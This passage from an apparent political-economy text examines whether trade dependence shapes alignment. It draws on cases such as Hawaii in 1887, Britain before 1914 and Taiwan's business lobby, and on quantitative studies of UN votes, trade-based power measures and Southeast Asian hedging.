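A trade lobby can oppose balancing even when the country as a whole would gain from it, because the loss of trade falls on few people. Take the earlier country with an income of 100, which would pay 3 for arms and face a one-in-two chance of losing trade worth 5. If the extra security is worth 9, the country gains from balancing, since the expected cost is only 5.5. Suppose the whole trade loss falls on exporters who earn 15 of the 100, while everyone shares the security and the cost of arms in proportion to income. The exporters get security worth 1.35 and bear expected costs of 2.95, so they lose 1.6. Everyone else gains 5.1. The exporters can stop the policy only if the government gives their losses more than three times the weight of other people's gains. That is possible if they are organised and fund election campaigns while most voters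 ignore foreign policy.

Leaders can also change their minds without anyone pressing them. Ministers who have spent years building up trade with a neighbour may start to value good relations for their own sake. A politician or editor who has been bribed or captured can support the neighbour without believing in good relations.

All of these can produce the same policy, so a researcher needs other signs to tell them apart.

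| Channel | Sign that it is at work |
|---|---|
| Lobbying | Firms and regions that would lose the trade want conciliation, while others in the same country do not. Policy shifts when the lobby gains or loses access to the government. |
| Changed view of the national interest | Officials and parties with no stake in the trade share the view, and still hold it after the trade shrinks. |
| Capture | Records exist of payments, jobs or an owner's instructions. The recipient changes position when the money starts or stops. |

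Capture is the hardest of these to document as it happens. Before 1914 Arthur Raffalovich, the Russian finance ministry's agent in Paris, paid French newspapers to write favorably about Russian loans. The public saw the proof only in the 1920s, when the newspaper *L'Humanité* printed his letters. Russia was France's ally against Germany, so in this case foreign money supported balancing.

A more recent case is Taiwan's Want Want group, a snack maker with a large business in China. It bought the *China Times* newspaper and a television company in 2008. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that the group's editors took instructions from Beijing's office for Taiwan affairs, which the company denied and sued over. In 2020 Taiwan's regulator refused to renew the licence of the group's news channel, citing repeated rule violations and the owner's interference in the news. Even if the report was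 right, it would not show that the coverage changed Taiwan's defence policy.

### What a trade agreement does to a small country

The political scientists Rawi Abdelal and Jonathan Kirshner took up Hirschman's theory in their 1999 paper "Strategy, Economic Relations, and the Definition of National Interests". They thought most readers of Hirschman had overemphasized the threat to stop trading. In their account, trade more often gives a large state influence by changing what the small state wants, which requires no threat.

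When a small country opens its trade with a large one, the people who benefit become richer and so more politically influential. Others then move into the favoured trades, and once they have built factories or planted crops for that market, they want their country to stay in the arrangement. The government may also want to stay, because it collects customs revenue or runs some of the trade itself. Importers, like exporters, come to support the arrangement. *The Economist* remarked in August 1939 that Latin American merchants who sold German goods at home tended to end up speaking for Germany to their own governments.

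Under a reciprocity treaty that took effect in 1876, the United States admitted sugar from the kingdom of Hawaii duty-free, and the king promised not to lease a port to any other power. Hawaii's sugar exports rose about tenfold by 1890. The treaty had a limited term, and La Croix and Grandy, in *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade*, show that its normal operation steadily weakened Hawaii's bargaining position, so that the United States could extract better terms later. Hawaii could have refused the treaty in 1876 and remained as it was, but a refusal ten years later would have ruined plantations that existed only because of the treaty.

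Washington asked for exclusive use of Pearl Harbor in return for renewing the trade treaty, and King Kalākaua did not want to grant it. In July 1887 an armed group linked to the planters and merchants, many of them of American descent, forced him to accept a new constitution that moved power to a cabinet and restricted the vote. He ratified the renewal, including the Pearl Harbor clause, that autumn. Hawaii's dependence on the American market had barely changed since the spring, but the people who lived by the trade now controlled the government. By the signs in the table, this was lobbying, though backed by armed force, and there is little to suggest that the king had changed his mind.

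The break-up of the Soviet Union is a harder test of the claim that trade redefines interests. The new states all depended economically on Russia in the 1990s, so if dependence shaped what leaders wanted, they should have moved in similar directions. Abdelal's *National purpose in the world economy* compares three of them. Lithuania turned to Europe and the West, Belarus sought economic reintegration with Russia, and Ukraine stayed between the two. Abdelal traced the difference to their societies, and above all to how each understood its national identity. Societies where nationalists had won the debate over national purpose saw dependence as a danger to escape, while those where nationalists were weak accepted it as a fact of life. This qualifies the 1999 argument considerably. Trade seems able to reinforce a friendly view of the stronger power but not to create one among people who regard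 that power as an occupier.

### British bankers and the German threat

Papayoanou makes the lobbying argument about great powers. He expects business ties with a threatening state to weaken a country's response most in a democracy, where leaders need public support for taxes and soldiers. Economic ties with allies would strengthen the response.

Papayoanou applied this argument to Britain and Germany before 1914. Germany was one of Britain's largest trading partners, and the City of London financed much of German trade. Britain held military talks with France from 1906 but never promised to fight. Lloyd George, then the finance minister, wrote in his memoirs that as war approached, the governor of the Bank of England told him the City was totally opposed to intervention. Most of the cabinet also opposed it until 2 August, two days before Britain entered the war.

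German business also wanted peace with Britain. Albert Ballin, who ran the Hamburg-America shipping line and knew the Kaiser well, helped to arrange talks in 1912 on limiting the naval race. The talks failed because the navy's chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, would not give up his ships. Commercial interests therefore restrained Britain, which might have deterred an attack, more than they restrained Germany, which launched it.

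Historians of the period give commerce a more mixed role. *The Fraying Bonds of Peace* (2026), a post for Cambridge University Press, argues that commercial and financial ties restrained all the great powers from risking a major war until those restraints weakened in the early twentieth century. Mulligan and Levy's *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914* argues that the same growth of interdependence made peace easier and, after 1911, helped create the conditions for a general war. Neither contradicts Papayoanou, but both make it harder to say that British trade with Germany by itself weakened deterrence.

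The British case is open to doubt for two reasons. First, ministers had other motives for avoiding a firm promise to allies. Many Liberals disliked an alliance with tsarist Russia, and the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, feared that a guarantee would make France and Russia reckless. Second, Britain was balancing by arming throughout this period. Its planned naval spending rose by more than half between 1908 and 1914, and the government cited German ships as the reason. The trade lobby, including the City, may have delayed a commitment to allies, but it did not stop the arming.

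In the 1930s British banks had large loans frozen in Germany, and British firms wanted German orders. On 16 March 1939, the day after Germany occupied Prague, the Federation of British Industries signed an agreement with its German counterpart in Düsseldorf to regulate competition. The British government, which had encouraged the talks, dropped the plan, and two weeks later it guaranteed Poland. Business interests were the same before and after the occupation, so if they had been the main cause of appeasement, the policy should have lasted longer. They may have helped to sustain it while the danger was in doubt.

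### Taiwanese business between Taipei and Beijing

Taiwan has been the main test case for these ideas since the 1980s. Trade across the Taiwan Strait grew from under 1 billion dollars in 1986 to over 22 billion in 1995, although Beijing claimed the island and threatened to use force. The American political scientist Scott Kastner sought to explain how trade could grow so quickly despite this hostility. According to the Taipei Times (2009) review of his book, his main hypothesis is that leaders who answer to "internationalist economic interests", meaning firms that depend on foreign trade and investment, are less likely to endanger economic stability.

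Those firms gained political influence when Taiwan became a democracy, because politicians could no longer ignore business associations. In 1997 the government magazine Taiwan Review complained in *Cross-Strait Dilemma* that the business community had repeatedly compromised the government's autonomy in policy towards China. Chen (2024) reports that some in President Lee Teng-hui's administration had already feared that Beijing would use businesspeople with interests in China to influence policy, or would hollow out the island's economy.

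Lee acted on that fear in 1996 with a policy of "no haste, be patient", which restricted large and sensitive investments in China. China had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan that spring, before the presidential election. Taiwanese firms were eager for a share of the Chinese market at the time, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2020), and they complained about the restrictions. But Lee could rely on voters who cared more about sovereignty and on those who feared that jobs would move abroad. In 1999 he infuriated Beijing by describing Taiwan and China as two states with a special relationship. By one critic's account, cited in Kastner's *Does Economic Integration Across the Taiwan Strait Make Military Conflict Less Likely?* (2006), the prospect of disrupting economic exchanges hardly deterred the advisers who drafted this formula, because they thought the exchanges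 harmed Taiwan.

The 2004 election is a better test because Taiwanese business was by then far more exposed to China. China took 67 per cent of the outward investment that Taiwan's government approved that year, while Taiwanese money made up only 11.5 per cent of foreign direct investment in China. President Chen Shui-bian, whose party officially supported independence, ran against Lien Chan of the Nationalist Party, which favoured closer ties. Chang Yung-fa, head of the shipping company Evergreen, had backed Chen in 2000 but endorsed Lien in 2004. Other prominent supporters of Chen kept quiet, and Lien's campaign printed a pamphlet of promises for Taiwanese firms in China. The lobby acted as the theory predicts, but Chen still won by about 0.2 percentage points.

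Fear of war also made Taiwanese voters cautious. In a survey that Kastner cites, 72 per cent supported independence if Taiwan could have it peacefully, and 73 per cent opposed it if it would start a war. Fear of war is enough to explain that reversal, and the same people might have answered the same way if Taiwan had sold nothing to China. Kastner judged the evidence ambiguous on whether economic integration made conflict less likely. The Taipei Times reviewer found it odd that he left out the American security guarantees to Taiwan, which restrain Beijing whatever the volume of trade.

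Business had its best years after 2008 under President Ma Ying-jeou, who signed a framework trade agreement with China in 2010. But in March 2014 students occupied the legislature for over three weeks to stop a follow-up agreement on services, and it never came into force. Domino Theory's book review *The Role of Taiwanese Businesses in Forming Economic Links to China* gives the plausible explanation that closer ties last only with the wider population's consent, which the firms had not won. In *Taiwan's China Dilemma*, Syaru Shirley Lin attributes the swings in policy to national identity, an explanation similar to Abdelal's for Lithuania and Belarus.

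Even Ma's years in office are weak evidence that Taiwan balanced less, since his government bought well over ten billion dollars of American arms. Better evidence comes from 2004 to 2007, when the opposition in the legislature repeatedly blocked a special budget for American weapons. But the opposition objected to the price and wanted to deny Chen a success, and nobody has shown that firms with interests in China led it to block the budget.

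### What defeats a trade lobby

A lobby needs access to the people who make policy. Ballin could advise the Kaiser but had no power over the navy, whereas the Hawaiian planters took control of the government. Kahler and Kastner (2006), in *Strategic Uses of Economic Interdependence*, compared the engagement policies of South Korea, Taiwan and China and found preliminary support for the idea that using trade to change another state's goals works better when that state is a democracy. Traders in a democracy have a way to press their case, which would explain the finding. But their opponents can also vote, and this has worked against Beijing in Taiwan.

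Trade also motivates some of those opponents. Producers who compete with imports gain when trade with the foreign power shrinks, and they may argue against it on patriotic grounds. British manufacturers who complained of German competition supported Joseph Chamberlain's campaign for tariffs from 1903. In 2014 small Taiwanese service firms feared competitors from the mainland, which gave the students' protest an economic argument. Whether a dominant power gains support therefore depends partly on what it sells. Cheap coal or machinery that nobody else makes will harm few local producers, but textiles or farm produce may create as many opponents as supporters.

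Foreign pressure can also make the lobby look like an agent of the enemy. In May 2004 a Chinese official said Beijing did not welcome "green" Taiwanese businesspeople, meaning those who supported Chen's camp. The following March Hsu Wen-long, founder of the plastics company Chi Mei and a well-known backer of Chen, published a letter endorsing the view that Taiwan and the mainland are one China. It appeared the day hundreds of thousands of people marched in Taipei against a new Chinese law authorising force. Beijing had silenced Hsu, but his letter was useless as persuasion because many Taiwanese assumed he had written it under duress.

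A 2001 Los Angeles Times opinion article, *China, Taiwan Move 95 Miles Closer to Political Cooperation*, claimed that every attempt by Beijing to influence Taiwanese politics since 1995 had backfired, and that the missiles of 1996 had increased Lee's margin of victory. This is probably too strong, since Beijing did gain regular contacts with opposition politicians by courting them. *Tackling Cross-Strait Paradox* (2023) more cautiously predicts that economic coercion provokes nationalist feeling in the target country, which can cancel the leverage that trade gives China.

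### When support at home blocks balancing

The exporters in the numerical example objected to balancing when security was worth 9. If the threat grows and security becomes worth 18, their share of it rises to 2.7, almost as much as the 2.95 that balancing costs them, and above about 20 they would favour balancing. So a trade lobby is most effective while people still disagree about how dangerous the foreign power is, as in Britain before Prague. The lobby must also have direct influence over the government, face no comparable group that competes with imports, and ask for things that matter to the coalition, such as refusing a base or a treaty. The foreign power has to stay in the background, because open threats make it seem more dangerous and discredit its friends.

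Hawaii met nearly all these conditions in 1887, and the United States gained the use of Pearl Harbor. Taiwan has met only some of them. Its traders have had access to every government since the 1990s, but they faced a rival that kept reminding voters why they wanted weapons.

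## Does trade dependence predict alignment across many countries?

Finland, Hawaii and Taiwan were all unusual, so they cannot show how often trade dependence changes a government's alignment. Researchers who compare many countries mostly find that governments that depend more on trade with a powerful state vote with it a little more often at the United Nations and give way to it more readily on commercial matters. Part of this pattern arises because friendly governments trade more with each other. Few of the studies cover alliances or weapons, which matter most for balancing.

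### Putting alignment into numbers

The UN General Assembly votes on dozens of resolutions a year and nearly every state takes part, so the commonest measure of alignment is how often two states vote the same way. The agreement rate can mislead. If two states disagree only about the Middle East, and the Assembly votes on the Middle East twice as often one year, their agreement falls although neither has changed its mind. In 2017 the political scientists Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten corrected for this by estimating an "ideal point" for each state in each year, a position *x* on a single line. In their model, the chance that a state supports a resolution rises with

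*d* · *x* − *h*,

where *h* is how hard the resolution is to support and *d* is how sharply it divides the two ends of the line. Resolutions that come back in nearly the same words year after year keep the line comparable over time. The distance between two states' points then measures how far apart they are, whatever the Assembly happened to discuss.

General Assembly votes rarely bind anyone, so a government can use one to please a trading partner while giving up almost nothing. Many resolutions also deal with trade itself, so Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, used their own measure of alignment. They combined Gallup polls on how people in 164 countries regard the American, Russian and Chinese leaderships with a score for how democratic each government is.

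Alliance treaties are much stronger evidence of commitment, but they seldom change. The United States and Japan signed their present treaty in 1960, so a researcher studying the two countries since then has no change to explain. Arms purchases are the measure closest to balancing, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute publishes figures on them. They also change slowly, because an air force that flies one country's jets needs that country's spare parts for decades.

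Event data record what governments do to each other. For *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, Fan, Wo and Xiang (2026) used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to search for major political events between every pair of UN members from 1950 to 2024. The model listed 833,485 events and scored each from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative). The 2024 scores include −8 for Chinese military drills around Taiwan, −6.5 for American tariffs on 18 billion dollars of Chinese goods, and +4.5 for a meeting of the American and Chinese defence ministers. The economists then combined the scores into a yearly figure for each pair. Tariffs and sanctions therefore count as bad relations, which matters when studying how relations and trade affect each other, but the paper's main result also held when economic events were separated from the rest.

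### Putting dependence into numbers

Researchers often measure a country's dependence on a partner by the partner's share of its total trade, or by trade with the partner as a percentage of national income. The two measures can rank countries differently. Suppose a closed economy has total trade equal to 10 per cent of its income and does 60 per cent of that trade with one partner. Its trade with the partner equals 6 per cent of its income. An open economy whose total trade equals its income, and which does 20 per cent of that trade with the same partner, has trade with the partner equal to 20 per cent of its income. The open economy is less dependent by the first measure but more dependent by the second.

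Neither measure accounts for how easily the country could replace the goods, and nor does Hirschman's index of concentration. Liu and Yang added this with the trade elasticity, θ, which is the percentage by which spending on one supplier's goods falls, relative to spending on its rivals, when that supplier raises its price by 1 per cent. θ is higher for clothing than for specialised machinery because clothing buyers switch suppliers more readily.

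In their model, if a country spends 10 on a supplier's goods and the supplier stops selling, the country loses goods worth about 10 × (1 + 1/θ) to it but keeps the 10 it would have paid. Its net loss is roughly 10/θ, which is 5 if θ is 2 and only 1 if θ is 10. A country's dependence on a supplier is the sum of these losses over all goods, as a share of its total imports:

*dependence of n on i* = Σ (1/θₖ) × (imports of good *k* by *n* from *i*) / (all imports of *n*)

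The power of *i* over *n* is the dependence of *n* on *i* minus the dependence of *i* on *n*.

The table shows an invented case with two countries and two goods. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of each country's imports that comes from the other.

| | Electronics (θ = 2) | Clothing (θ = 10) | Plain total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A buys from B | 4 | 30 | 34 | 4/2 + 30/10 = 5.0 |
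| B buys from A | 14 | 1 | 15 | 14/2 + 1/10 = 7.1 |

A has power over B, by 7.1 − 5.0 = 2.1, although A looks more than twice as dependent as B by import shares alone. Most of what A buys from B is clothing that it could get elsewhere, while B relies on A for electronics. Much of Taiwan's measured power comes from semiconductors in the same way.

The formula is an approximation that works when each supplier has a small share of the market, so it understates extreme dependence. Liu and Yang mention that Japan bought about 87 per cent of its critical minerals from China in 2010. If θ for such minerals were 2, their exact equation would give a loss about five times as large as the approximation does. Their main measure also sorts all goods into 21 broad groups, which can hide a monopoly over one small but vital product.

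### China, the United States and the choice of measure

Liu and Yang calculated power between pairs of some 200 countries and territories from 2001 to 2021. China's power over most countries rose, and it had far more than the size of its economy would predict, especially in Asia and South America. The United States had less power than its size would predict over almost every country. Its power was greatest in the Americas and over allies such as Japan and Australia. Countries that depended heavily on China tended to depend somewhat less on the United States, although both had power over much of South America. Yang told Harvard Gazette that the European Union would have power over China if it acted as one country, but that China has power over each member individually.

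The measure counts only imports, because in the basic model an exporter that loses a customer can move its workers to other products at no loss. Hirschman, however, emphasised exporters' fear of losing a buyer. Liu and Yang also tested a measure of dependence on export markets. Its effect was about half that of the import measure and not always statistically significant. That result favours their choice, but they were explaining how often governments deal with each other, which may not respond to the same pressures as alignment.

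In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) count lost customers as well as lost suppliers, and they include the links between industries. If Vietnam can no longer buy Chinese cloth, its garment factories produce less, and the firms that sell them thread and electricity lose business too. The researchers use a table of who buys what from whom among 80 economies and 50 industries to simulate cutting off trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries, one pair at a time. Firms in the simulation can move part of the lost trade to existing partners, at fixed prices. The researchers measure power as the difference between the two countries' losses, each as a share of that country's economic activity.

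If trade between two countries broke off, one side would lose more than four times as much as the other in the median pair, and only one pair in seven is close to balanced. Belarus would lose over a tenth of its economic activity in a break with Russia, and Vietnam would lose about a tenth in a break with China. Russia and China would each lose a fraction of a per cent. These are short-run losses, before prices adjust and firms find new partners, so they measure how bad the first months of an embargo might be.

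The two studies disagree about the most important pair, the United States and China. By Liu and Yang's measure, China was in the stronger position from 2001 to 2020. Bhattathiripad and Veetil find the United States stronger than all 79 of its partners, including China, and China stronger than all the others. The most likely explanation is that the United States buys much more from China than it sells there. This makes the United States look more dependent if a measure counts only imports, but not if it also counts the sales China would lose. A study of whether dependence on a rival restrains either country would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which one depends more, according to the measure it used.

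### More power, more diplomacy

Liu and Yang tested whether governments act on unequal dependence. They measured engagement between pairs of governments from 2001 to 2021 by counting visits, requests, offers, complaints and negotiations, but not military force, among millions of events in ICEWS, a database that software compiles from news reports. They compared each pair of countries with itself in other years, controlling for the pair's total trade and the gap between their economies. When the imbalance of power within a pair rose by one standard deviation, a typical year-to-year swing for that pair, engagement was 38 per cent higher the next year, or 19 per cent higher starting from the median pair. The effect was larger for goods with low elasticities, such as chemicals, medical instruments and electrical machinery.

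Among the fifteen countries that already belonged to the European Union in 2000, unequal dependence had no effect distinguishable from zero. This fits Hirschman's theory fairly well, because EU members have given up the right to interrupt trade with one another. The sample is small, but the effect was much stronger in pairs of one EU member and one outsider.

Liu and Yang's events measure engagement, which can happen without alignment. They count Italy's support for Russia when Russia cut off gas to Ukraine in 2006, but also Vladimir Putin's 2015 visit to Rome, when he tried to turn Italy against European sanctions. Liu and Yang acknowledge that they cannot tell who got their way, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the meeting. Their result supports the step in the four-step chain set out at the start at which a power uses dependence, but leaves open whether the weaker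 government then changes its policy. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) study concessions theoretically in *The Fragmentation Paradox*. They conclude that a country that reduces its trade with a rival may need to concede less to keep the peace, but that war may become more likely because both sides have less reason for restraint.

### Votes on human rights, and on whether China is a market economy

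In a 2013 article, the political scientists Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps examined whether trade with China affected the foreign policy of African and Latin American countries from 1992 to 2006. Each year the General Assembly votes on resolutions that condemn particular countries for human rights abuses, and China always votes against them. Flores-Macías and Kreps found that many governments that traded more with China began to oppose these resolutions or abstain. In *No Strings Attached?* (The Diplomat, 2013), they give the example of Costa Rica, which had a long record of supporting human rights. They argue that China need not have intended this shift, since these countries needed China more than it needed them. Angola's trade with China, for example, equalled 25 per cent of its national income in 2006.

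The size of the effect depends on which of Flores-Macías and Kreps's figures is used. The Journalist's Resource's *Foreign policy and trade* reports that a 1 per cent increase in trade brought a 0.02 per cent convergence with China's position. If that proportion held for large changes, a government that voted with China half the time would do so about 52 per cent of the time after its trade with China had grown tenfold. The summary also reports a 12 per cent increase in convergence for a typical rise in the trade's importance to the partner, which is not trivial. Flores-Macías and Kreps cautioned that the votes are non-binding and that governments may sacrifice little by using them to show allegiance.

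Robert Ross concluded in 2006 that economic cooperation did not bring UN votes closer together, and in 2010 Kastner found no relationship between China's foreign economic ties and alignment. Flores-Macías and Kreps answered that such studies had concentrated on Southeast Asia and on particular cases.

In *Buying Influence?* (2016), Kastner then tried a different test, using data on how far governments had accommodated Beijing on Taiwan, on Tibet, and on whether to recognise China as a market economy. Recognition makes it harder for a country to impose high anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods. Governments that depended more on trade with China were more likely to grant it, but the evidence on Taiwan and Tibet was ambiguous. This pattern is consistent with governments using commercial concessions to protect commercial interests while keeping sovereignty questions separate. It is also consistent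 with trade lobbies working mainly on matters that affect their own business, as they did with Finnish oil imports. In the later *Do China's Foreign Economic Ties Lead to Influence Abroad?*, Kastner found that governments with closer economic ties to China criticised it less over Hong Kong and Xinjiang, though the effect varied with the context.

Benny Kleinman, Ernest Liu and Stephen Redding use a broader measure of economic ties in *International Friends and Enemies* (2024). A country's economic friends are those whose productivity growth raises its income, and its enemies are those whose productivity growth lowers it. Using data on UN votes and strategic rivalries, they found that countries which became closer economic friends also became closer politically. China's rise in trade helped them separate cause from effect, because it changed other countries' fortunes for reasons those countries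 did not control. Rivalry is closer to balancing than UN votes are. But an economic friend may gain just as much in return, so the result concerns shared prosperity as much as dependence. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has published a similar finding, based on data from 1990 to 2015, that countries begin to vote more alike after signing a regional trade agreement.

A power can also offer access to its market in exchange for votes, as Wagner's bargaining argument would suggest. *The Geoeconomics of Imports*, a 2026 paper, argues that the United States imports more from temporary members of the UN Security Council to win their votes. These votes matter more than votes in the General Assembly because Security Council resolutions can authorise force or impose sanctions. In this case, the United States increases its imports because it wants the vote, but a researcher who saw only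 the trade and the votes might conclude that dependence came first.

### Friends trade more

The main difficulty with all these correlations is that alignment also causes trade. Fan and her colleagues measured this effect by tracking trade between pairs of 32 large economies in the years after their relations changed, controlling for anything that affected one country's trade with all its partners. A permanent improvement in relations of one standard deviation raised trade by about 22 per cent in the long run. An improvement of that size is about as large as the deterioration in relations between the United States and China around the 2018 trade war. Even temporary improvements raised trade for five to seven years. Sanctions explained roughly 18 per cent of the effect and tariffs less than 3 per cent, so most of it came through channels that the study did not separate.

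State-owned companies are one plausible channel. *State Control and the Effects of Foreign Relations on Bilateral Trade* (Davis, Fuchs and Johnson, 2017) compares trade by state-owned and private firms in China and India, and finds that the state firms' imports responded more strongly to political relations.

Liu and Yang's second test supports the same conclusion. They looked at countries where a close election had brought a new party to power, which changed relations with other governments for reasons those governments did not control. When relations soured, the other governments bought less from the country that had held the election. A deterioration of one standard deviation moved a government's power over that country from the median to the 85th percentile. Because governments reduce their dependence on states they have fallen out with, hostile pairs would show little dependence and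 friendly pairs a lot, even if dependence had never changed any government's policy.

Sudan shows how a third factor can produce the same pattern. The United States imposed a trade embargo on it in 1997, partly over its human rights record, and Sudan's trade with China rose from 1 to 10 per cent of its national income within a decade. A government condemned for its human rights record has reason both to oppose human rights resolutions and to find a customer that does not care about the issue. Costa Rica's case is less clear. Its exports to China, largely computer chips, were already growing when it switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in 2007, but the free trade agreement and a Chinese-built stadium came after the switch.

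### Can instruments settle the direction?

To separate the two directions, economists look for an instrument, meaning something that changes trade but can affect alignment only through trade. Liu and Yang built one by combining what each country imported between 1995 and 1999 with later changes in each exporter's share of the world market for those goods. A country that bought a lot of machinery in the 1990s became more dependent on China as Chinese firms gained share in the world machinery market, whether or not its government was friendly to Beijing. With this instrument, greater imbalance still led to more engagement, including when they left the importing country's own purchases out of the exporter's world share.

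The instrument has weaknesses. Countries that bought machinery in the 1990s differed from those that bought food, and some of those differences may affect diplomacy directly. A formal test rejected the assumption that all 21 groups of goods yield the same estimate. Liu and Yang reply that the outlying groups contribute little to the overall estimate, and the result held when they dropped the five most influential groups. More important here, they used the instrument to test whether dependence produces diplomatic activity, but not whether it moves a government towards the stronger side.

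Fan and colleagues tested this using changes in transport costs, which affect trade for reasons unrelated to politics. They found little evidence that the resulting changes in trade affected later alignment. This is probably the most direct statistical evidence against Hirschman's mechanism. However, they measure the volume of trade between two countries, and a large volume may be balanced, in which case Hirschman would expect no influence. Their benchmark sample also consists of big economies, which have the most alternatives, so it could miss an effect on a small country that sells most of its exports to one neighbour.

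### From votes to alliances and weapons

The best estimates of trade's effect on alignment are therefore small for UN votes and doubtful outside economic matters. Even these may be too high, because few of the studies of China can fully rule out that friendly relations led to trade, rather than the reverse. Trade could have a large effect on a few very dependent countries even if its average effect is small, but the regressions do not show this.

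Any effect on alliances is probably even weaker, because governments concede most readily when little is at stake. Voting against China on human rights gives a government almost no extra security, but an alliance against a power that might invade could be worth far more than the trade.

There is little direct evidence on balancing, because none of these studies takes defence spending, arms purchases or the signing of an alliance as its outcome. When Liu and Yang added the most intense events to their count, including military aid, formal military agreements and acts of force, the effect on engagement grew slightly. But they pooled these events with all the others, and a military agreement might mean that the weaker country had submitted or that the two were already friends. They also found that unequal trade had more effect on engagement where the two countries' military strength was unequal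 too, so the extra engagement might reflect fear of the stronger country's army as well as fear of losing access to its goods.

Alliances also affect trade. Fan and her colleagues found that poor relations reduce trade less between formal allies, so an ally can quarrel with its protector with less risk to its trade than other states. A statistical test of whether dependence prevents alliances would need data on many governments that were free to choose an alliance and depended on the rival to different degrees. Most of America's present alliances in Asia date from the 1950s, before China had much trade to withhold, so the data contain few such choices.

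## Why do Southeast Asian states trade with China but keep security ties to the United States?

Southeast Asian governments, even long-standing American allies, have to decide how far to cooperate with the US military. Many of them trade more with China than with any other country. By national customs figures for 2024, China made up roughly a quarter of goods trade for Vietnam and Cambodia, a fifth for the Philippines and a sixth for Malaysia. Ikenberry (2015) called the pattern a dual hierarchy, with the United States on top in security and China in trade.

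The United States still buys more than China does from some Southeast Asian countries. In 2024 it bought about 30 per cent of Vietnam's exports and nearly 40 per cent of Cambodia's, while both countries imported much of their cloth, parts and machinery from China.

The export figures below are for 2014 and come from Ross (2019), *On the fungibility of economic power*. The last column gives the percentage of respondents in a 2026 survey who would side with China if forced to choose.

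| State | Exports to China, 2014 (% of national income) | Defence ties with the United States | Would choose China, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 16.5 | Port calls, joint exercises, surveillance flights | 68.0 |
| Singapore | 12.1 | Naval and air bases open to American forces | 66.3 |
| Vietnam | 10.8 | Defence talks, occasional port visits | 40.8 |
| Thailand | 9.3 | Ally since 1954, hosts large joint exercises | 55.0 |
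| Philippines | 4.8 | Ally since 1951, American access to nine bases | 23.2 |
| Indonesia | 2.7 | Joint exercises, arms purchases | 80.1 |

### What Southeast Asians would choose

In January and February, Lin, Martinus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,008 officials, academics, business people, journalists and others for *The State of Southeast Asia*, published by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research institute in Singapore. They asked which power the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's eleven-member bloc, should align with if it had to choose. Fifty-two per cent chose China and 48 per cent chose the United States.

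The share choosing the United States over China rose from 53.6 per cent in 2020 to 61.5 per cent in 2021, according to *Majority of Asean will choose US over China if forced to decide* (2021). The Jakarta Post (2024) reported 61.1 per cent for 2023 and 49.5 per cent for 2024, the first year in which China led. The United States recovered to 52.3 per cent in 2025 but fell behind again in 2026. The 2026 average included Timor-Leste for the first time, and without it China's share would have been 51.4 per cent.

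Lin and colleagues suggest that countries with deep economic ties to China lean towards Beijing. Five of the six countries in the table fit this fairly well, but Indonesia, which depended least on the Chinese market in 2014, had the largest majority for China. Cambodia also contradicts it, since 57.7 per cent of respondents there chose China in 2020 (Deogracias 2020) but only 39 per cent did in 2026, although the country still relied heavily on China. In Singapore the share choosing China rose from 47.1 to 66.3 per cent in a single year. Trade relations don't change that fast, so respondents were probably reacting to something else. More than half of them named American leadership under President Trump as a top geopolitical concern.

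The survey is limited evidence of alignment because the respondents were not a random sample and most of them do not make foreign policy. Only 6.3 per cent thought that ASEAN really had to choose between the two powers. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in July 2026 that neither power was forcing ASEAN to choose, according to AsiaOne's *US, China not forcing Asean to choose sides* (2026).

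### Market dependence without military exposure

In 2006 the political scientist Robert Ross argued that smaller states accommodate a rising power when they are exposed to its armed forces as well as its economic strength, and that economic strength alone does not have this effect. South Korea and Taiwan, within easy reach of China's army and missiles, had become more careful about Chinese interests, while states that the American navy could protect had less reason to be.

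His 2019 article tested this against Hirschman. He objected that Germany was rearming in the 1930s while it bought more from southeastern Europe, so nobody can tell whether the trade or the rearmament moved its neighbours. He therefore looked for countries that depended on China's market but lay beyond its military reach, and found that Malaysia, Singapore and Australia fit by 2014. He knew of no such case in European history, though Iceland, which relied on Soviet oil and stayed in NATO, may be one.

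All three countries moved closer to the United States as their exports to China grew. American warships visited Malaysian ports 15 to 20 times in 2005 and more than 30 times in 2013. Malaysia's exports to China were worth four times its exports to Japan, its next-largest customer, yet by American accounts in 2014 it let American aircraft use its airfields to track Chinese submarines. Singapore agreed to host up to four American coastal warships.

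Ross also notes that a power needs less leverage to deter a government from doing something new than to make it change what it already does. This limits his finding that dependence on China did not make these states abandon the United States, because Chinese trade could prevent balancing merely by deterring Malaysia from signing an alliance it has never had. We don't know whether Malaysia would have signed one if it had sold less to China. But it adopted neutrality in the early 1970s, long before China became an important customer, so trade can at most have helped to preserve the policy.

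The evidence also stops in 2014. China has since built airfields and harbours on reefs in the South China Sea and greatly enlarged its navy. If Ross is right, the nearby maritime states should have become more accommodating. The Philippines did after 2016, but it resisted China more strongly after 2022, when Chinese forces were even stronger. Military exposure can therefore lead a government to accommodate or to resist, as we would expect from Walt's account of threats.

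### Disagreement over hedging

Evelyn Goh regards hedging, or keeping useful ties with both powers, as a deliberate policy. In *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* (The Asan Forum, 2016), she counted Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore as the clearest hedgers. When China became more assertive at sea after 2009, these governments strengthened their defence ties with the United States, but Malaysia and Indonesia also began regular defence talks with China. *Variations on a (Hedging) Theme* (2016), Cheng-Chwee Kuik's comparison of Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, explains such simultaneous moves as insurance against every kind of risk. A government that fears China may also fear that the United States will leave the region, in which case it would need working relations with Beijing.

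Goh found that Southeast Asian defence spending grew by 45 per cent between 2005 and 2014, and Vietnam's by 128 per cent. Some of this growth was recovery from the 1997 Asian financial crisis, but the maritime states bought mainly ships and aircraft to patrol waters that China also claimed. She concluded that the region's middle position had moved towards the United States while its trade with China boomed.

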